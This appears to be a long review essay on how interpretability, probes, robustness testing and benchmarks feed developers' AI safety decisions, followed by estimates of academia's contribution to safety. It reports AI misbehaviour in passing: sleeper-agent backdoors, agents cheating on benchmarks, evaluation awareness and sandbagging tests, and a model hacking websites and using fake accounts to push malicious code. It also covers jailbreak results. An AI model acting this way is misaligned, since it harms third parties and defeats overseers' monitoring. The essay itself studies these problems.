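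Asking the models worked at least as well as any tool when the models told the truth, but when they didn't, the best tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools used gradients to estimate how much each piece of information affected the decision, an approach image researchers had developed years earlier. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected the information in the prompt, whether or not the model had used it. Zeiler and Fergus found the same problem in 2013 with image features that were very active but hardly affected the answer.

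Zhong and colleagues consider their simple rules a favorable setting, so the failures are discouraging. However, they used ready-made autoencoders for the original model, and these may have lacked features for rules the model learned afterward.

Success rates also depend on how researchers plant the behavior. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model talked about its planted bias and how successful an auditor was when using only conversation. Nobody knows how readily a model would talk about a harmful goal that developed by accident.

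### Sparse autoencoders against probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, tested whether these could help detect harmful intentions in users' prompts, including disguised ones. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new disguises. One classifier was an ordinary linear probe on the activations of the language model Gemma 2. The others could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The team expected the sparse autoencoder classifiers to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

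Each classifier's score was the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1. The linear probe scored above 0.99 even on unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature couldn't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones even in the training examples. About 20 features were enough for familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. More training on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

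The autoencoders also discarded relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on activations that an autoencoder had reconstructed, the probe's score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05.

The autoencoders helped the team find faults in the data. One feature responded to question marks, which led the team to discover that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before comparing the autoencoders with the probe. The probe performed better, but the autoencoders may have improved its performance by exposing the fault.

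In a parallel project, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found no way of adding sparse autoencoders to simpler methods that consistently improved on the simpler methods alone (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025). In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline. Their negative result is more credible because they had wanted the autoencoders to perform better.

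Marks disagreed about what the DeepMind experiment had tested, arguing that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce classifiers that work better on new data. Marks also argued that a probe isn't really interpretability if researchers use it only to classify. On that view, the useful result came from a standard statistical classifier, and safety research contributed the choice of what to detect. DeepMind's conclusion doesn't depend on whether probes count as interpretability, because the team wanted to know which method would help.

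Probes can also detect deception, which is closer to classical AI-risk concerns. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a probe's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat responses. At that threshold it caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses, but the researchers still considered it too weak to be a robust defense.

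### The turn to practical goals

DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after these results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's later, broader shift from trying to explain networks completely to solving particular safety problems, starting with the simplest method. The team judges its progress by *proxy tasks*, measurable problems that resemble the ones it expects in future systems.

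The main example of steering is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behavior fell to zero. The model had also become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers had to consider whether steering itself had caused some of the bad behavior. If it hadn't, AI-risk writing contributed more here than the method did, because steering was already a simple technique and Bostrom's worry about testing gave researchers a reason to use it this way.

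*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that a field judged by performance will keep whatever beats the baselines, whether or not it produces understanding. This matters most where a baseline can't work. For example, training a probe requires labeled examples, and it may not be possible to collect ones that distinguish a model that reports what is true from one that reports what people believe. Marks thinks much of interpretability's value lies in such cases. Another researcher doubted they would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

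Probes have become practical monitors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as a classifier based on a full language model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using a probe for most cases and the language model for the 8 percent where the probe's output was least certain produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

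In November, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reported that a probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 percent for a language model that read the text. When the researchers replayed recorded attacks and counted each flagged attack as blocked, the attacks' success rate fell from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. But a replay can't show how attackers would respond to the probe. Kramár and colleagues found that their own techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted.

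These monitors are among the most useful results of research on activations, and their basic method goes back to Alain and Bengio. But they address misuse by people, while the classical AI-risk authors wrote mainly about systems with harmful goals of their own.

### A decade of robustness on images

The standard test for robust image classifiers still resembles the one Mądry and colleagues used in 2017. Their network correctly classified 45.8 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs that had been altered to fool it. By 2024 the best network reached about 74 percent, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, with half as much alteration allowed, the best result was about 60 percent.

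The improvement on CIFAR-10 is real, and the later tests were stricter. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined several attacks into a standard set called AutoAttack and tried it on more than 50 published models. All but one were less robust than first reported. RobustBench, a public ranking started the same year, used AutoAttack to compare new defenses.

Still, ordinary networks classify nearly all unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so a large gap remained after a decade of research on one of the simplest versions of the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 percent even with far more computing power. They found a similar limit for people, because some altered photographs no longer clearly showed the original object. Much of the progress came from using the same method, adversarial training, with larger networks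 and huge numbers of computer-generated training images.

### Robustness methods on language models

Adversarial training is harder to apply to language models than to image classifiers. For images, researchers can state exactly which changes an attacker may make and check whether the label is right. People who attack a language model can write anything, and judging whether a reply is harmful often requires another model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that this makes even measuring progress difficult.

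Adversarial training helps when the task is narrow. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested it on language models that classified text, including a version of the old spam-filter problem. Without it, larger models were not consistently more robust. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to improve, but used more computing power in total. For every model tested, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did, although the trends suggested that larger models might eventually favor the defense.

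Testing defenses against the strongest available attack carried over better to language models. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of whom had worked on image classifiers, published *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 recent language-model defenses, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Language-model researchers had relied on attacks that were too weak, the same mistake Biggio described in earlier robustness research.

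Separate filters have performed better than many attempts to make the model itself robust. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested filters that screened a model's inputs and outputs. The filters reduced the success rate of a large set of automated attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent and raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. They were trained classifiers, so this defense also used inherited methods. Automated attacks have continued to improve. The system that Alfano and colleagues built to produce training data for their probe got past the target model's defenses on 84 of 100 harmful objectives, compared with 54 for an earlier system allowed the same number of attempts.

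Writers on AI risk asked whether adversarial training removes bad behavior or only teaches a model to hide it, a question the image researchers had no reason to ask. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to behave harmfully only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. Adversarial training could make a model better at recognizing the exact trigger, so that it behaved well without it and looked safe. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues used adversarial training to stop models from confessing to hidden behavior, and the stronger version of this training made the behavior harder for auditors to find.

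Both experiments depended on techniques developed outside AI-risk writing, but they revealed the danger because they addressed an AI-risk question. On an ordinary robustness benchmark, a lower rate of bad behavior would have counted as an improvement.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A safety benchmark can also mislead if its scores rise whenever models become more capable. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Dan Hendrycks, tested for this in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting ordinary progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

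1. They collected dozens of language models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities.
2. They used principal component analysis to combine these into one capability score for each model, which captured as much of the variation between models as possible.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their scores on a safety benchmark, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

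The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 for safety. The third and fourth models each have ranks that differ by one place, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A safety benchmark with this result would add little information beyond the capability score.

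Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA had correlations of about 0.8 with model capability, even though people with safety motives had created both tests. Some tests of bias and of resistance to attack had much lower correlations. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

The method came from measurement science, where Campbell and Fiske proposed the same kind of check in 1959. Ren and colleagues also asked whether safety research was changing anything. If models become more truthful simply because they become more capable, that is good news, but a project to raise truthfulness scores may add little. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, because a benchmark that produced random numbers would also have a correlation near zero.

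Some later benchmarks were designed to separate safety from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes honesty from accuracy. Testers ask a model neutral questions to find out what it treats as true, then pressure it to say something else. A model that makes an honest mistake therefore doesn't fail the test, though it might fail TruthfulQA. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest.

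What a benchmark measures can also change as models improve. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs could reveal knowledge that a model had but couldn't report, such as a writer's native language. For Qwen3-8B, descriptions of a few activations were better evidence of such facts than the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 could infer much more from the text alone, so for that model the same questions mostly test how well it can draw inferences from the text.

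Weak standards are also common outside safety research. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only about 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests to compare models.

### What a measurable target makes possible

With a good measure of a problem, AI systems can do much of the search for solutions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this on ten faults in small language models in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Deception, power seeking and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people score it, are close to the classical concerns of AI-risk writing. Others, such as social bias, privacy violations and hallucination, come mainly from research on ethics and language processing.

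For each fault, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results. Each trial allowed about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmark's questions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

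They scored each method by the share of possible improvement it achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score of 1 a method closed on each benchmark, then combined these fractions with a geometric mean. For example, a method that raises one benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 and another from 0.5 to 0.6 closes 0.5 of the first gap and 0.2 of the second, so its combined score is √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.32. If the second score didn't improve, the combined score would be zero. This meant the agents couldn't succeed by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

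For all ten faults, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. At about $4 an hour per agent, a team of five cost roughly $130 for that time, excluding chips. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour.

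The comparison favors the agents because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per fault, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Still, one benefit of a good measure is that it makes trying many methods worthwhile. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point made no clear difference in 30 further runs.

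The agents relied heavily on existing research. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, 98 percent of their methods built on one earlier approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review in a single run, the agents achieved 20.7 percent of the possible improvement, down from 29.4 percent. Some of the faults were chosen partly on the basis of AI-risk writing, but the agents used benchmarks and published training methods to reduce them. This supports Hendrycks's argument that safety researchers should create good measures.

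In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The score covered only the same ten faults, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

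Measurable targets also give agents a reason to cheat. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In some, the agent tried to imitate the benchmark in its training data or mislead the system that reviewed its plans.

The approach gives agents nothing to optimize when no benchmark measures a dangerous fault. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that important parts of alignment research are too vague to score and too difficult for people to check. Even without trying to deceive anyone, AI agents could then produce a convincing argument that a new system is safe, with errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice.

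## What developers and evaluators use in safety decisions

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer has to decide how dangerous the model is and what protections it needs. The large AI companies publish some of their reasoning in *system cards*, documents that accompany new models. Anthropic also publishes *risk reports*, which cover all its models at once. These documents are the best public record of which research methods developers use in release decisions.

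### A rule for sorting the evidence

A system card may describe dozens of tests that had no effect on the decision, so it is more useful to start from the developer's conclusions and look at the reason given for each. A conclusion rests on behavioral evaluation if the reason is what the model did in a test or in monitored use. It rests on robustness testing if the reason is how well a defense resists people trying to get past it. It rests on interpretability if the reason is something researchers found in the model's weights or activations. If the developer gives several reasons, the conclusion should be classified mainly by the one it most depends on.

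The influence of AI-risk writing should be recorded in a separate column, because a test can use an old method to answer a question from that literature. For example, an ordinary benchmark might measure whether a model conceals its goals.

### One system card worked through

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is more permissive, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organizations it has vetted. The table sorts seven of the card's conclusions.

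| Conclusion | Main reasons | Kind of evidence | Contribution of AI-risk writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model may significantly help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Virology tests, expert ratings | Behavioral evaluation | Part of the motive for testing |
| It can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Expert ratings, team exercises | Behavioral evaluation | Part of the motive for testing |
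| With safeguards, the risk from known weapons is low but not negligible | Classifiers, access limits, rewards for finding flaws | Robustness testing and security | Little |
| It is well below Anthropic's own researchers in ability | Research tasks, the pace of progress, outside testing | Behavioral evaluation | The scenario of AI that speeds up its own development |
| The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low | Audits, monitoring, incidents | Behavioral evaluation, with interpretability as a check | The scenario of AI that evades oversight |
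| Fable has no known critical *jailbreak*, a way around its safeguards | Attacks by Anthropic and outside testers | Robustness testing | Little |
| The model resists malicious instructions hidden in material it reads better than earlier Claude models | An outside benchmark | Robustness testing | Little |

Four of these conclusions rest mainly on behavioral evaluation, three on robustness testing and none on interpretability. Anthropic did examine the model's internals, but to help check whether its alignment tests were reliable. This work takes up about four of the 49 pages on alignment.

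The conclusion about misalignment is the hardest to classify. Anthropic's monitors found the model getting around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses they covered, and found no long-term strategic deception. Planned tests had not changed Anthropic's estimate of the risk, but it still raised the estimate from "very low" to "low", citing incidents of unplanned behavior in cybersecurity tests.

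AI-risk writing most clearly influenced the tests for *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below one's ability) and the tests of whether the model can complete a secret task without a monitor noticing.

### How Anthropic judged the biological risk

For known weapons, Anthropic relied partly on automated tests. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions that included images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. In another test, it had to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA manufacturers' screening, and it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens.

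Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work in a laboratory, which is a problem of construct validity. Anthropic said it was hard to be sure whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, so it applied the protections meant for models that have crossed it.

Human judgment mattered more for new weapons. Experts developed scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading specialist). The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave a 4. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third rated it 0.

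In a separate exercise, biologists worked with specialists in language models to protect crops from an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell plant specialists' work from that of other biologists, and the best team of nonspecialists beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organizers that the nonspecialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. It still judged, without using a formula, that the model couldn't replace rare experts in weapons development, because the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

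The next version required the same judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted results from two team exercises in which 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no submission in the series had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the threshold for new weapons, but he called such assessments "a function of vibes" and complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what score would have crossed the threshold.

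### What the safeguards changed

Robustness research most directly affects who may use a model. Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable's safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity allowed the company to make the model available to everyone.

But the safeguards' effect on risk depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. If it would have released the model anyway, the safeguards prevented some misuse. If it would have restricted the model to vetted customers, the safeguards mainly let many more people use it, and the total risk may have gone up. The release documents don't establish which it would have done.

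### Evidence from other developers

OpenAI also relies heavily on observing behavior. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Decoder, lists four of the company's checks: fixed tests, monitoring during training, monitoring of internal use, and AI agents that look for misbehavior. All four count as behavioral evaluation under the rule above. The list suggests that Anthropic's reliance on behavior isn't unusual, but it is short and secondhand, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't use interpretability.

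METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of *rogue deployments*, in which AI agents operate inside a company without its permission. Four major developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to this outside assessment. The scenario came from AI-risk writing, where Omohundro described much the same problem in 2008 with the example of a chess robot that copies itself to other machines.

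### Why the risk of misalignment was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the company's most detailed argument about misalignment. It has eight main claims and separates known misalignment from two unknown kinds, one that affects a model's behavior broadly and one that appears only in certain contexts. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic divides the risk from each kind into three factors:

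risk = probability of misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of harm not prevented

Mowshowitz points out that this formula is true by definition and that nobody knows how to measure its parts. Still, it shows that risk can be low for different reasons. If the probability is 10 percent, the potential harm is 2 units and safeguards fail to prevent half of it, the risk is 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1. With equally good training and safeguards, a more capable model that could do 100 units of harm would have a risk of 5.

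Anthropic's first claim is that its models probably lack strong *covert capabilities*, the skills needed to plan and act without a monitor noticing. In tests, the models reasoned poorly when they couldn't write their thoughts down, and they were bad at disguising what they did. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. A model with strong covert capabilities might also hide them from the tests.

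Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

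Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz had a similar concern. Anthropic had unintentionally given models internet access in 141,006 test runs, and the models had hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when trouble at OpenAI led it to review its old records.

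METR's explanation makes it hard to argue that any one research program has already greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI. That argument requires showing that the risk would have been much higher without the program, but if the models were too limited to cause a catastrophe, the risk would have been low anyway. The research may still have prevented smaller harms, and it may matter more for future models.

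METR and Anthropic know from testing that the models' capabilities are limited. Because testing doesn't make a model less capable, it reduces risk only if a worrying result would lead the developer to delay the model, restrict it or add protections.

The case for a benefit is stronger for biological misuse. Anthropic treats its models as already capable of helping someone make a known weapon, so limited capability can't fully explain its low estimate of that risk. The company attributes much of the low estimate to safeguards.

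### What outside evaluators could see

METR described its October review as relatively lightweight. METR based the review only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made minor changes but kept its conclusions.

For the Mythos 5.1 system card, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR agreeing with Anthropic is therefore less independent than a second set of measurements would be.

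Access to evidence has varied. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of an earlier report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and reviewed both the February version and a revised one. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

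Those redactions matter because the estimate was close to a safety threshold. One of Anthropic's reasons for finding that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold was that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR's November estimate of the acceleration was about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic nevertheless decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz disagreed, and readers can't check either view against the redacted evidence.

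Companies also choose which of their tests to publish, so their published reasons may differ from the ones that persuaded their executives. Mowshowitz, often a critic, thought Anthropic had disclosed a good deal that it could have kept private. That makes it less likely that the company deliberately hid its worst findings, but it doesn't replace access to the evidence.

### Models that notice tests

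Even a fully open evaluation can mislead if the model recognizes it. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats the problem as part of a wider decline in *monitorability*, or how well monitors can catch a misbehaving system. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the system's actions and written reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

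An invented example shows how suspicion can distort a result. A model misbehaves 0.1 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 5 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test cases, the evaluators will measure

0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 5% = about 0.3%

If the model has the same suspicion in only 10 percent of real conversations, it will misbehave in about 4.5 percent of all real conversations, 15 times the measured rate. Running more tests would make the 0.3 percent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 4.5 percent.

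This is a particular problem for methods taken from measurement science and product testing. A standard error doesn't account for this kind of distortion, and keeping a test hidden doesn't help if the model can recognize a kind of test it has never seen. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for instance by removing inconsistencies in simulated files and tools, but this becomes harder as models get better at noticing small clues.

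A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the results when the level of suspicion differs between tests and ordinary use and the suspicion changes how the model behaves. The 96 percent figure doesn't show how often the same model suspects a test in ordinary use, or that it behaved differently because of its suspicion. If it were equally suspicious everywhere, the test results might still predict its behavior well.

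These explanations can be hard to separate, as an incident during AISI's testing shows. In July, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access turned on and some safeguards turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to accept malicious code.

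Newer Claude models attacked less often in a replay of the scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the drop came from better training or from awareness of the test. Either would lower the attack rate, so the rate alone can't settle the disagreement.

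### Interpretability as a check on evaluations

Developers have begun to use interpretability to deal with models' awareness that they are being tested. Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suppressed signs of this awareness and measured whether behavior got worse. Developers can also use natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to look for suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5's awareness of evaluations was significant and "not always verbalized". It also found that verbalized awareness was significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

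Interpretability also helped Anthropic understand some of Mythos 5's reckless actions. The analyses indicated that the model was aware it was breaking the rules as it acted. A record of the actions alone might not have ruled out that the model had misunderstood its instructions. This is useful for diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the analyses prevented any harm.

In the August risk report, Anthropic argued that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests, but acknowledged that such awareness might be more common than it believed. Mowshowitz found the evidence from NLAs somewhat reassuring, but objected that awareness would undermine the tests much more if a model were dangerously misaligned, because it would then have a reason to behave well during them.

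A numerical example illustrates his objection. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned, and a safe model would pass their test 95 percent of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to about 2 percent. If awareness lets the misaligned model pass 90 percent of the time, a pass barely lowers the probability, from 10 percent to 9.5 percent.

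Independently checking the model's activations could make such a pass more informative, but NLAs can be wrong, and steering can itself cause bad behavior. Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the content of its own written reasoning.

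## Estimates of how much mainstream research contributed to AI safety

In 2020, many people who worked on AI safety believed that hardly anyone else did. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours had estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on it, and Bostrom had said that any one of the office buildings along a highway probably had more resources than the whole effort. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, objected that such estimates left out everyone who did useful work for other reasons. He made a rough model of what academics in neighboring fields contributed and concluded that it was at least on the same order as what the organized safety groups contributed.

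### Leech's model

Leech counted anything that helps people control AGI as AI safety. The safety groups were MIRI, Bostrom's institute, the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and independent researchers. Perhaps a third of their work took place at universities, and Leech counted it as theirs to avoid counting it twice. He then estimated what share of all other academic AI research was relevant:

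relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI research that tries to make systems more capable.
- S is the share that tries to make present systems safe, which Leech called short-term safety.
- CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety, meaning the control of AGI.

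Leech estimated that the academic field has 84,000 to 103,000 people. The other inputs are illustrative. Suppose the field has 90,000 people, C is 0.8, S is 0.05, and CS and SL are both 0.1. Then 72,000 people work on capabilities, and the work of 7,200 of them also helps with short-term safety. Another 4,500 work on short-term safety directly, for a total of 11,700. A tenth of that work carries over to AGI, so the field contains the equivalent of 1,170 relevant researchers.

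Leech then discounted the estimate by 80 percent, because people who aren't trying to solve a problem are less likely to solve it. That leaves the equivalent of 234 full-time safety researchers. For comparison, a review of the safety literature had found about 110 AI researchers who published in 2019, most of them in or close to the safety groups.

The size of the field hardly affects this result. The number of relevant researchers is 1,092 if the field has 84,000 people and 1,339 if it has 103,000. SL, the share of short-term safety work that carries over to AGI, has a much larger effect. If it is only 1 percent, the estimate falls from 234 to about 23.

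Leech acknowledged that SL might be close to zero if present and future systems have fundamentally different safety problems. In 2020 that was a serious possibility, because it was unclear whether AGI would resemble the neural networks of the time. Interviews with 17 AI safety experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) suggest that opinion later moved in Leech's favor but remained divided. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be much like current language models, and four expected something quite different.

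Some of Leech's choices made the estimate lower. He left out companies, social scientists and the best-known academic safety centers, and gave universities no credit for training students or influencing policy. But he warned readers not to trust his model's averages, because the range of possible answers was so wide.

### Replies to the estimate

Buck Shlegeris, who later founded the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thought there was about a 30 percent chance that Leech was roughly right. He believed that alignment probably needed focused attention, and that people working on something else would rarely help with its core problems. He estimated that safety-focused groups did about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value.

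As an illustration, if 110 safety researchers did 70 percent of the valuable work, the total would be 110 / 0.7, or about 157 units, where one unit is the work of one safety researcher. The 1,170 relevant academics would have done the other 47 units, or about 0.04 each, which implies a discount of about 96 percent relative to a safety researcher.

However, Leech's own discount of 80 percent gives the same 70 percent if SL is 2 percent instead of 10. Leech and Shlegeris might therefore have agreed about how much less useful an unfocused researcher is, and disagreed only about how much research is relevant at all. The model multiplies SL by the share of value left after the discount, so the total doesn't show which factor is wrong. The model may also penalize academics twice for not trying to solve the AGI problem, because Leech meant the overlap terms to account for that, and the discount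 accounts for much the same thing.

Vojta Kovařík, another AI researcher, asked how much less useful a person's work is if they have never heard of the risk from AGI. He thought the loss might be only 10 percent but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98 percent.

| Assumptions | SL | Discount | Academics' contribution, in safety researchers | Safety groups' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovařík's lowest discount | 10% | 10% | 1,053 | 9% |
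| The worked example | 10% | 80% | 234 | 32% |
| Shlegeris's share, from a higher discount | 10% | 96% | 47 | 70% |
| Shlegeris's share, from a lower SL | 2% | 80% | 47 | 70% |
| The worked example with a lower SL | 1% | 80% | 23 | 82% |
| Kovařík's highest discount | 10% | 98% | 23 | 82% |

Kovařík didn't conclude from the high discount that safety researchers should ignore universities. If academics' work is 98 percent less useful when they don't know about the problem, persuading them to aim at it makes their work 50 times as valuable. With a 10 percent discount, persuasion would add only about a ninth to its value.

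Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, agreed with Leech's central point but noted that it applied to most causes. Little money goes directly to preventing aging, for example, but much of biomedical research bears on it. Counting indirect help makes AI safety look less neglected relative to other causes only if AI safety receives more such help than they do. Another commenter made the same point about animal welfare, which people don't call crowded just because many academics study animals. Leech accepted this for ranking causes, but replied that the absolute amount of help still matters to people planning safety research, who need to know whether thousands of others are about to join them.

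Adam Shimi, who worked on alignment, objected that Leech had counted the benefits of capabilities research without its costs. Shimi argued that almost all work by safety groups helped safety more than it helped capabilities, while most mainstream research was neutral or did the opposite. This objection affects a large part of the estimate, because 720 of the 1,170 relevant researchers in the worked example come from capabilities research. Without them, academics contribute the equivalent of 90 safety researchers, fewer than the 110 in the safety groups.

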